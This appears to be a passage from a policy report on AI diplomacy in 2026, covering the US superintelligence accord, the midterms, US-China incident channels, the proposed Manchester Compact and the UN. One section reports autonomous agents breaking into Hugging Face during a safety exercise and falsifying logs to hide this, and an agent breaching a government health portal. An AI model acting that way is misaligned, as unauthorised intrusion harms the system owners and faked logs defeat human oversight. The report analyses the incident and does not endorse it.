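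Officials seem to have acted because they were worried. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that their concern had grown since Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. This supports the weaker version of the refusal reading, on which governments refuse limits because they don't yet see enough danger. Sixteen months after mocking hand-wringing about safety, the same officials used legal powers against a leading American developer.

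These measures are still far from a binding international limit, since they applied to the release of models and did not require any company to stop training. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who points out that such controls widen the gap between the models companies have internally and those the public can use. That gap would also make it harder for other governments to know how advanced American developers' models were.

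Other countries could not learn much from the review process either. Officials finished the voluntary review framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the text, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported. In September a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed it to write rules for frontier AI. Foreign governments also need it, since China can't judge whether American reviews restrain anyone if it can't read the framework.

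### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of oversight, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
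2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The subjects are close to the severe risks that ministers named at Seoul. The US administration, often blamed for removing severe risks from international texts, had included much of the same material in a domestic one. Its officials may object less to addressing these risks than to discussing them with ninety other countries.

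The accord is weaker than the Seoul company commitments on the point that matters most for limits. Business Standard's account includes no level of risk at which a company must stop developing a model. The companies choose their own auditors, and there is no single testing method. The accord creates no new legal duties, though the government may turn it into law later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Around the same time, he said he would not slow AI down.

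On the day of the signing, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Treaty proposals usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If American officials use the same word for ordinary AI products, a proposal to ban superintelligence will be easy to misunderstand or ridicule.

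Three days after the midterm elections, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that it would make states rich. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reported the post and a Justice Department task force on criminal uses of advanced AI. The administration seems to want fast development with some controls on who can use the results. That leaves more room for domestic safety rules than Vance's speech suggested, but not much more for a treaty that slows the leading developers.

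### What a Democratic Congress can change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, so Trump will face an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure combines worries about safety and electricity bills, so it doesn't show how many voters want limits on frontier AI.

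A few Democrats do want binding limits on AI. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the committee responsible for AI, has asked for less: enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes her priorities and warns that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability.

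Some Republicans also support safety rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down and let federal officials step in if a system was causing harm. In September the Senate blocked a different shutdown bill, from the Republican John Kennedy. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and that Vance said the government saw no crisis coming after outages hit Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration in November.

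Democrats would need Republican votes to override a Trump veto. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) puts Democrats at 256 House seats to 169 for Republicans and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. For an override, at least two dozen House Republicans and about a dozen Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

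Congress has even less power to act alone on a treaty. Only the president can negotiate one, and two-thirds of the senators voting must then approve it. Congress can hold hearings, fund inspectors and pass domestic rules that a later treaty could build on. It can't make Trump propose limits on AI to China, although his government has agreed to hold an AI dialogue with Beijing.

A change of party might not make the United States any less competitive with China either, because the parties look more alike on this subject than the administration reading implies. WilmerHale notes that Democrats have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to Chinese buyers, and Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may restrict such exports before the new members arrive. Tighter controls could give Washington something to offer in a negotiation, but Beijing regards them as an attempt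 to hold it back.

### How the effects could outlast the administration

Even if Trump's government did cause the retreat, a new president could easily reverse only some of its decisions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and later dropped the Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries. His successor could revoke his orders just as quickly. Repealing a statute is harder because it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually 60 senators. A weak federal law that stopped states from writing stronger ones could therefore bind several later governments. According to National Law Review, the election has made such a law much less likely.

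A new administration could sign an executive order faster than it could rebuild lost expertise. The US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's government set up to test advanced models, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in staff and leadership have affected the center's capacity and independence. A treaty would require people who can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a government that had lost them would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

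Exports may be the hardest to reverse. Kratsios offered other countries American infrastructure that they would own, and new sources of finance to pay for it. Each large data centre built this way would add a site for inspectors to watch under a limit on training and give another government an expensive asset to protect. A later president could stop new sales, but recovering the chips already abroad would be much harder.

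Diplomats tend to start from the last agreed text, and the New Delhi declaration has nothing on severe risk for them to build on. But the order to Anthropic showed that a US government can restrict a frontier model within hours, using powers it already has. A president who wanted to keep an international promise about the use of such models could cite that order as a precedent, though a restriction on training might need new law.

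Other governments will also remember how often American policy changes. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and began leaving again when Trump returned. It also left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese officials considering a limit on frontier AI would have to ask whether the next president would keep it.

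If each presidential election had a 25% chance of producing a government that abandons the agreement, the agreement would have about a 56% chance of surviving two elections (0.75 × 0.75) and a 44% chance of failing, even if no one cheated. In the earlier made-up example, a government that put the chance of cheating at 30% needed an agreement to cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. At 44%, it would need a cut of 6.4 points. The real effect should be smaller, because a rival can see an open withdrawal coming and respond, whereas secret cheating might give it no warning.

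Senate approval would make an American promise somewhat more credible by showing support from both parties, but it would not guarantee that the promise lasted. The Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range missiles, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

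## Negotiations outside the summits and what they show

In February 2026, governments at New Delhi endorsed a declaration that did not mention risk. By late September, many of them were discussing the dangers of AI again, in talks between the United States and China, in plans for the G20 group of large economies, and at the United Nations. The change of venue may help explain this, but AI agents had also broken into other organisations' computers over the summer, which gave governments a new reason to worry.

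### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cited. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

At Seoul, ministers had written about models that might one day evade human oversight. A leading American company's agents had since done something similar, and one had entered a foreign government's system. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Two governments can share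 that worry without trusting each other or agreeing about superintelligence.

### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. They agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

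On 24 September Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders still endorsed the channel and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry described the outcome similarly but called the technology AI.

Neither government announced a legal duty to use the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out. The specialists who spoke to VOA described what a working channel would involve:

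1. Each government requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects it to cover agents that gain unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
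3. Each side assigns technical staff to the channel.
4. Staff pass the gravest cases quickly to the two leaders. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, puts incidents affecting nuclear command systems in this group.

The notification threshold would be the first threshold for dangerous AI that Washington and Beijing had agreed on. It would set when one government should notify the other after something has gone wrong, while the thresholds planned at Seoul could have set when a developer should withhold a model.

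Verification would be partial. A government can often detect an intrusion into its own networks, but it cannot know about an incident that the other side keeps quiet at home. It also has to decide whether to believe the other side's explanation. Suppose American officials find Chinese agents in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. If it would say so 95% of the time after a real accident and 80% of the time after an attack, the call raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 54%. If Beijing also hands over logs that an attacker could fake convincingly only 20% of the time, the probability rises to 86%. The channel would be much more useful if each side shared technical evidence, which both may be reluctant to do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two governments protect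 sensitive information.

### What the November meetings produced

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Regularly comparing test methods could help a later treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous result. But the exchange Bessent described would not commit anyone to withhold a model that did badly in testing.

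Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Most of what is known about the AI results comes from the American side. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

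This understanding comes closer to a limit on the use of AI than anything at the four summits, and it goes further than the earlier agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned nuclear decisions. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. An officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is "involved" in some sense, and a rival could not tell that officer from one who had studied the plan for an hour. This makes compliance much harder to check from a distance than it was for the 1963 nuclear test ban.

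In Geneva the same month, the American government also opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons that would have given a similar principle legal force. This supports the reading that the government refuses binding limits, since the two subjects were close and the main difference was legal force.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application, and calls the announcement a new move for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China. A day earlier, at the APEC summit, he had opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, while conceding that it had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті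 АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

These two statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by many countries but not to a deal with Xi. That would support the venue reading and fit Michael Kratsios's complaints in New Delhi about global bureaucracies. But this is a generous interpretation of a promise without content, and other American decisions that month were evidence against it. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

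Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He believed the United States was ahead but China was close enough to think it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He made these comments before Shenzhen, and the understanding on military AI went only a little beyond the September deal, because it included a principle without definitions and a promise of unspecified guardrails.

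Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. Together with McGuire's point, this suggests that a lead makes it easier for the United States to talk but harder to accept an equal limit, since the leader gives up more. If China caught up, limits might become a fairer bargain, but Washington might be too alarmed about China to discuss them.

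The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. No outcome seems to have become public by early December.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The United States hosts the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, and Britain then takes over the presidency. On 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency to broker a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his pitch as Britain acting as an honest broker.

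Burnham gave the details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards:

1. People keep control of AI systems and are able to identify problems and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
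3. Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
4. AI benefits the public, including in science and medicine.

None of these caps the capability of a model or the size of a training run. The principle of human control comes closest, though how close depends on how strictly governments apply it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A government that took both the letter and the principle literally would have to stop companies building such systems until the evidence improved. Burnham did not go that far, and said he did not want to be alarmist.

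Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, set out in a November essay, included measures to manage the pace of frontier development. The compact does not address pace, so on this point Amodei was asking for more than the prime minister, who wants to regulate the industry.

The compact offers the best basis for verification of any proposal in late 2026. If independent experts assessed companies in every G20 country by similar methods, governments would learn something about each other's developers. How much they learned would depend on who chose the experts and whether foreign governments could read their findings. The British institute was due to publish draft international technical standards before the Miami summit, and these might settle some of those questions.

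The G20 is an odd venue for fixing the faults of the AI summits, because it shares several of them. It has a rotating host with great influence over the agenda, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law, and it works by consensus. Its advantages are that it has only about twenty members, including the United States and China, and that officials spend a year preparing for each leaders' summit. Burnham can put frontier AI at the top of the agenda, just as Macron could put investment there, but the 2028 host may have other priorities.

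Politico compared Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to a 4 December summary by the Greek news site ENIKOS. In 2009 the G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators but cannot force any country to obey. International banking regulators then agreed on tougher rules for how much capital banks must hold, and most members wrote versions of them into domestic law. An international AI standard with no legal force of its own could similarly become binding on companies through domestic law. It would not be a fully binding international limit, since a state could drop the rule without breaking a treaty, but it might restrain developers in practice.

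Two conditions that helped in 2009 are missing. The financial crisis had already cost every large economy a great deal of money, and the United States wanted common standards. Now the United States is asking the G20 not to create anything like the Financial Stability Board for AI. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham's fallback is a "coalition of the willing" that could adopt the standards without the United States. Like the landmine treaty, it would leave out the country whose conduct matters most. Politico expected no substantive move in Miami.

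The British plan is evidence against the theory that London follows Washington on AI. British and American decisions matched at all four summits, but Burnham is now promoting a plan that the White House opposes. He has tried to soften the difference by offering Britain as a bridge. Carter (2026) reported in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* that he presented it this way at the UN in September. If the compact ends up as a text that Washington can sign without changing anything, the old pattern will have continued.

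### The United Nations

AI was also prominent at the UN General Assembly in late September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, summarises the week. On 21 September, after the Hugging Face breach, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. On 22 September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Macron and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

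On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight by the following year, The Brussels Times reported. He was near the end of his term, so his successor would have to do most of the work. His request was not binding, and it came from him rather than from the states that would have to accept the oversight.

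China wants the UN to have the central role. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September and said it was ready to keep talking to the United States. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), a group based largely in China, gave some idea of what a central UN role might mean in their earlier report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. They proposed a UN-centred system and listed loss of control among the risks that Chinese policy already addresses. They also criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. This matters for any bargain because Beijing will probably ask for chips in return for restraint, and Washington was tightening chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting.

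The UN could in principle produce binding law. The Security Council can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China each have a veto there. The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text by majority, but no state has to join. Binding both countries through the UN would therefore require their consent, as it would in any other forum, and the US president says he will not accept the UN's authority.

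Countries also made smaller arrangements in November. China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, 聯合新聞網 reported. The United States reportedly signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. In response, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive circles and to drawing ideological lines, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Countries can create more forums without getting closer to a common rule, and each new group gives the countries it excludes another reason for suspicion.

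### A change of venue or a change in fear

To find out whether the venue mattered, one would want to change the forum while governments' fear of AI stayed the same. Between February and September both changed:

| | Before the July break-in | After the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **AI summits** | Paris and New Delhi: no severe risk in the texts | No summit yet |
| **Other forums** | Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026: a Board of Trade followed | Incident channel, understanding on military AI, proposed Manchester Compact, UN calls for control |

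No AI summit has taken place since the Hugging Face breach, so nobody knows whether a government frightened by the breach would raise loss of control at a summit. The meeting planned in Switzerland for 2027 may help answer that.

As the table shows, Trump and Xi met in the same format in May and September but agreed on the incident channel only in September. Officials may have started preparing the AI talks in the spring, but the available evidence suggests that a meeting between the two leaders was not enough by itself to produce the agreement.

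Macron's case is similar. In February 2025 he hosted a summit whose text dropped severe risk, and nineteen months later he was asking the UN for stronger controls. Part of the difference may be that he wanted investors to feel welcome at the summit and had no such concern at the General Assembly. But he could have given the same speech at the UN in September 2025. The simplest explanation for the timing is that he, like many others, had become more worried.

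Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office in July. His warning followed a cyberattack that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He said AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not established who was responsible. In the United States, a series of outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director shortly before he announced the joint guardrails.

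The July break-in is best seen as the most visible of several events that made AI seem more dangerous during 2026. The Trump administration had already restricted access to American models in June because of their hacking abilities. Even so, the diplomatic response was small compared with what Oliver Guest had in mind when he wrote of a moment that would make extreme measures possible. Leaders who set up a telephone line and promise to discuss testing are worried, but they don't yet seem to believe they must stop anyone.

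The results of each track can now be set side by side:

| Track | Date and parties | Content | Binding? | Verifiable? | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue and incident channel** | September 2026; US and China | Exchange views on risks, alert each other to incidents | No legal duty announced | Only partly, through incidents the other side can detect | Venue, slightly |
| **Understanding on military AI** | 19 November 2026; US and China | A human involved in major military operations | No legal text published | No method announced | Venue on substance, refusal on legal form |
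| **Joint guardrails** | Announced 20 November 2026; US and China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None yet |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposed 30 November 2026, for agreement in November 2027; Britain to the G20 | Control, transparency, independent assessment, public benefit | Not as a G20 agreement | Partly, if outside experts can publish | Administration, slightly, because allies want more than Washington |
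| **Declaration on human control** | 21 September 2026; 22 countries | AI must stay under human control | No | No method known | Little either way |
| **Guterres's framework** | Called for on 23 November 2026; all UN members | Risk management with independent oversight | Undecided | That is its purpose | Little either way |

Governments have talked about dangerous AI more readily in these forums than they did at Paris or New Delhi, but none of the texts or announcements limits the training or release of frontier models. That outcome is very likely if the leading states are refusing limits, but it is also quite likely if another forum could eventually produce them, since treaties take years and these talks are only three months old. If the probability of seeing no limit by December 2026 was 95% in the first case and 85% in the second, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the absence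 of limits is very weak evidence of refusal.

The case for the administration reading is slightly stronger than the table suggests, because British, French and Finnish leaders have asked for controls that Trump rejects. But these countries signed or shaped weak texts while Trump was in office and less worried than he is now, and they have far less to lose from a limit than the two leading states. Their support for controls is therefore weak evidence of what another American president would accept.

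### First steps and substitutes

People who welcome the talks see them as groundwork. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. An incident channel would also create some of what a treaty needs: rules requiring companies to report to their governments, shared definitions, and officials in both capitals who know each other.

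Nuclear history is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and the partial test ban followed within weeks. In September 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Eight months later they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles.

The order of events is misleading, however. The superpowers had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and missile limits since 1969, so talks on limits were already under way when they set up the hotline and signed the accident agreement. With AI there is an incident channel, but neither government has proposed a limit for the other to consider, and the channel won't start that negotiation.

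The opposite worry is that talks take the place of limits. After a frightening incident, voters and legislators want their leaders to act. A dialogue, a set of principles or a voluntary accord like the one companies signed at the White House lets leaders show that they have acted, with almost no burden on their own developers. Bessent was open about this when he said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The Manchester Compact could have the same effect, since governments can answer calls for restraint during 2027 by pointing to a summit in November. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

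Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches at the UN but said the urgency required practical solutions. He wants every country to license AI systems, make companies and executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. A country can do most of this without a treaty or an international meeting, and a large market such as the EU might put real pressure on American and Chinese companies by doing so.

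Talks can replace limits, though, only if governments would otherwise have pursued them. In 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had a proposal for limits that the dialogue could displace, so the talks have probably done little harm so far and may have done some good. The risk that talks replace limits would be greater after a much worse incident. Governments might then seriously consider stopping some training runs, and a government that wanted to avoid this could offer to improve the hotline instead.

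## Future events that would tell the readings apart

The 2026 talks did little to separate the three readings because the forum and the level of fear changed together. A future event will be better evidence if one condition changes while the others stay much the same, or if a government has to take a burdensome step, such as letting in inspectors, passing a law or holding back a model.

### Changing one thing at a time

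If Trump and Xi agreed in 2027 to cap training runs, with no new scare beforehand, that would favour the venue reading. The US government and the level of fear would be unchanged, so the forum would be the best explanation. If a new president took office and American officials soon asked for thresholds at the AI summits again, that would favour the administration reading. If Trump's own officials endorsed a summit text about loss of control, greater fear would be the most likely cause, because neither the forum nor the government would have changed. That would lend some support to the weaker version of refusal.

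Perceived danger is the hardest condition to hold constant, because models improve and incidents happen between meetings. It helps to compare short periods, such as a new president's first six months and the old president's last six, when officials knew about roughly the same models. Comparing 2029 with 2025 would mix the effects of a new president with those of four years of progress in AI.

The midterm elections changed less than they might seem to, because the same president still negotiates with China. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, includes the view of Wu Xinbo of Fudan University that the result had not altered Trump's basic approach to Beijing. Meetings before January 2029 will therefore test only this administration's approach.

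### Cheap and costly signals

A government can send some signals whatever it intends to do, but others would leave it worse off if it didn't mean them. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of sending the second kind. A government can sink costs, which means accepting a loss now whatever happens later, or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer a loss later if it breaks its word. Delaying a model sinks costs, because the developer loses revenue and perhaps part of its lead. Ratifying a treaty ties a government's hands, because breaking it damages the government's reputation and lets other parties retaliate.

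A little algebra shows which signals are worth watching. Let b be what a government gains from looking cooperative, c the cost of the signal, and v the value it places on an agreement that the signal would help to bring about. A government that will never accept limits sends the signal if

b > c

and a government that is open to limits sends it if

b + v > c

A signal distinguishes the two governments only if its cost is between b and b + v. If, for illustration, b is 5 and v is 20, both governments would sign a declaration that cost 1, but only the open one would admit inspectors at a cost of 15. Neither would close its leading AI company at a cost of 40.

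The Soviet Union, which had long resisted inspections, sent a signal of the middle sort in the 1980s. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, and the next year he let American scientists set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although the United States was still testing. If he had only wanted to look peaceful, he could have given a speech and conceded much less. In December 1987 the two countries signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases.

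For frontier AI, admitting a rival's inspectors to data centres would probably be the strongest sign that a government would accept binding limits, since it can't take back what they learn. A law obliging developers to stop at a set threshold would also be strong evidence, but less so if it took effect only once China passed the same law, because a government that expected China to refuse could pass it without expecting to be bound. Delays also need careful interpretation. The White House's request over GPT-5.6 probably cost OpenAI sales, but officials could lift the restriction whenever they liked and had promised nothing to any other country. The request is good evidence that they were worried, but not that they would let a treaty bind them.

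To tell the readings apart, a commitment must also require a government to give up something it supposedly won't. Export controls cost American chip companies a great deal, but a government determined to win the race would impose them anyway. An equal cap would demand a larger sacrifice from the United States, as the leader, than from China, so Chinese acceptance of one would reveal less than American acceptance.

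Strong signals of openness to limits are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of refusal. Suppose a government open to limits had a 10% chance of admitting inspectors in a given year, and a closed one had a 1% chance. Admitting inspectors would give a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of openness, while a year without them would give a ratio of 99/90, or 1.1, in favour of refusal. If the years were independent, five in a row without inspectors would give a ratio of about 1.6, enough to move someone from 50% to 62% for refusal.

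### Why another declaration would tell little

In September 2026 G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. They agreed to apply "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches to emerging technologies, where appropriate", and to reserve new regulation for problems those approaches can't handle, as MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* reported. Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, praised the result.

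Canada had signalled beforehand, according to Stan, that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, but it still joined the consensus. Britain also joined, and three weeks later its prime minister promised a global AI deal. His promise was consistent with the principles, since a government can always argue that existing rules don't cover a model that escapes its developer's control. The wording suited both governments that wanted no new rules and those that wanted many.

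The New Delhi declaration was similarly easy to sign. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, says that negotiators left out the word "inclusivity" and changed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" to a "Trusted AI Commons". The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from parts that it thought duplicated UN work. China also endorsed it, although few Chinese people attended. If negotiators remove whatever a government might object to, its signature mostly shows that they made the text acceptable.

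Companies can also sign statements that commit them to little. On 4 December King Charles III received executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles. Under these principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

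A declaration would be more informative if it included something that one of its signatories had recently refused. The White House has asked the G20 not to create AI oversight bodies. If Trump signed a leaders' text that created one, that would be surprising on both the refusal and the administration readings, even though the G20 can't compel anyone.

### Tests already on the calendar

| Event | What differs from Paris in 2025 | Expected on the refusal reading | Expected on the venue reading | Expected on the administration reading |
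|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue**, round scheduled for 27 November 2026 and later ones | Forum; more fear | Hotline and talk about testing, no inspectors | Movement towards mutual checks, then limits | Talk without limits while Trump is president |
| **G20 in Miami**, 14–15 December 2026 | Forum, with the US as host; more fear | Text on growth and innovation | The same, since the US sets the agenda | The same |
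| **Geneva AI summit**, 21–22 June 2027 | Host; more fear | No limits; severe risk may return to the text if fear matters | Broad declaration, no limits | US resists any return to thresholds |
| **G20 in Manchester**, 27–28 November 2027 | Forum, with Britain as host; more fear | Voluntary text | A fair chance of something stronger | Allies want more, the US dilutes it or stays out |
| **New US president**, 20 January 2029 | US government; fear unknown | Limits refused again | Limits only if the forum changes too | Work on thresholds resumes, wherever governments meet |

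**The US–China dialogue** is a different forum under the same US president. Its aims so far are modest, and even a government determined to win the AI race could want all of them.

Either side's behaviour when the channel becomes inconvenient would be more informative. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had telephone links. A government that reported an embarrassing accident at one of its own AI companies before the other side detected it would be accepting a real disadvantage.

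A Chinese concession on AI before January 2027 should count for less as evidence that Beijing supports limits than one made when no trade deadline is near. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop a spiral of export controls. Beijing therefore has a reason to be agreeable about AI before the truce expires, whatever it thinks of limits.

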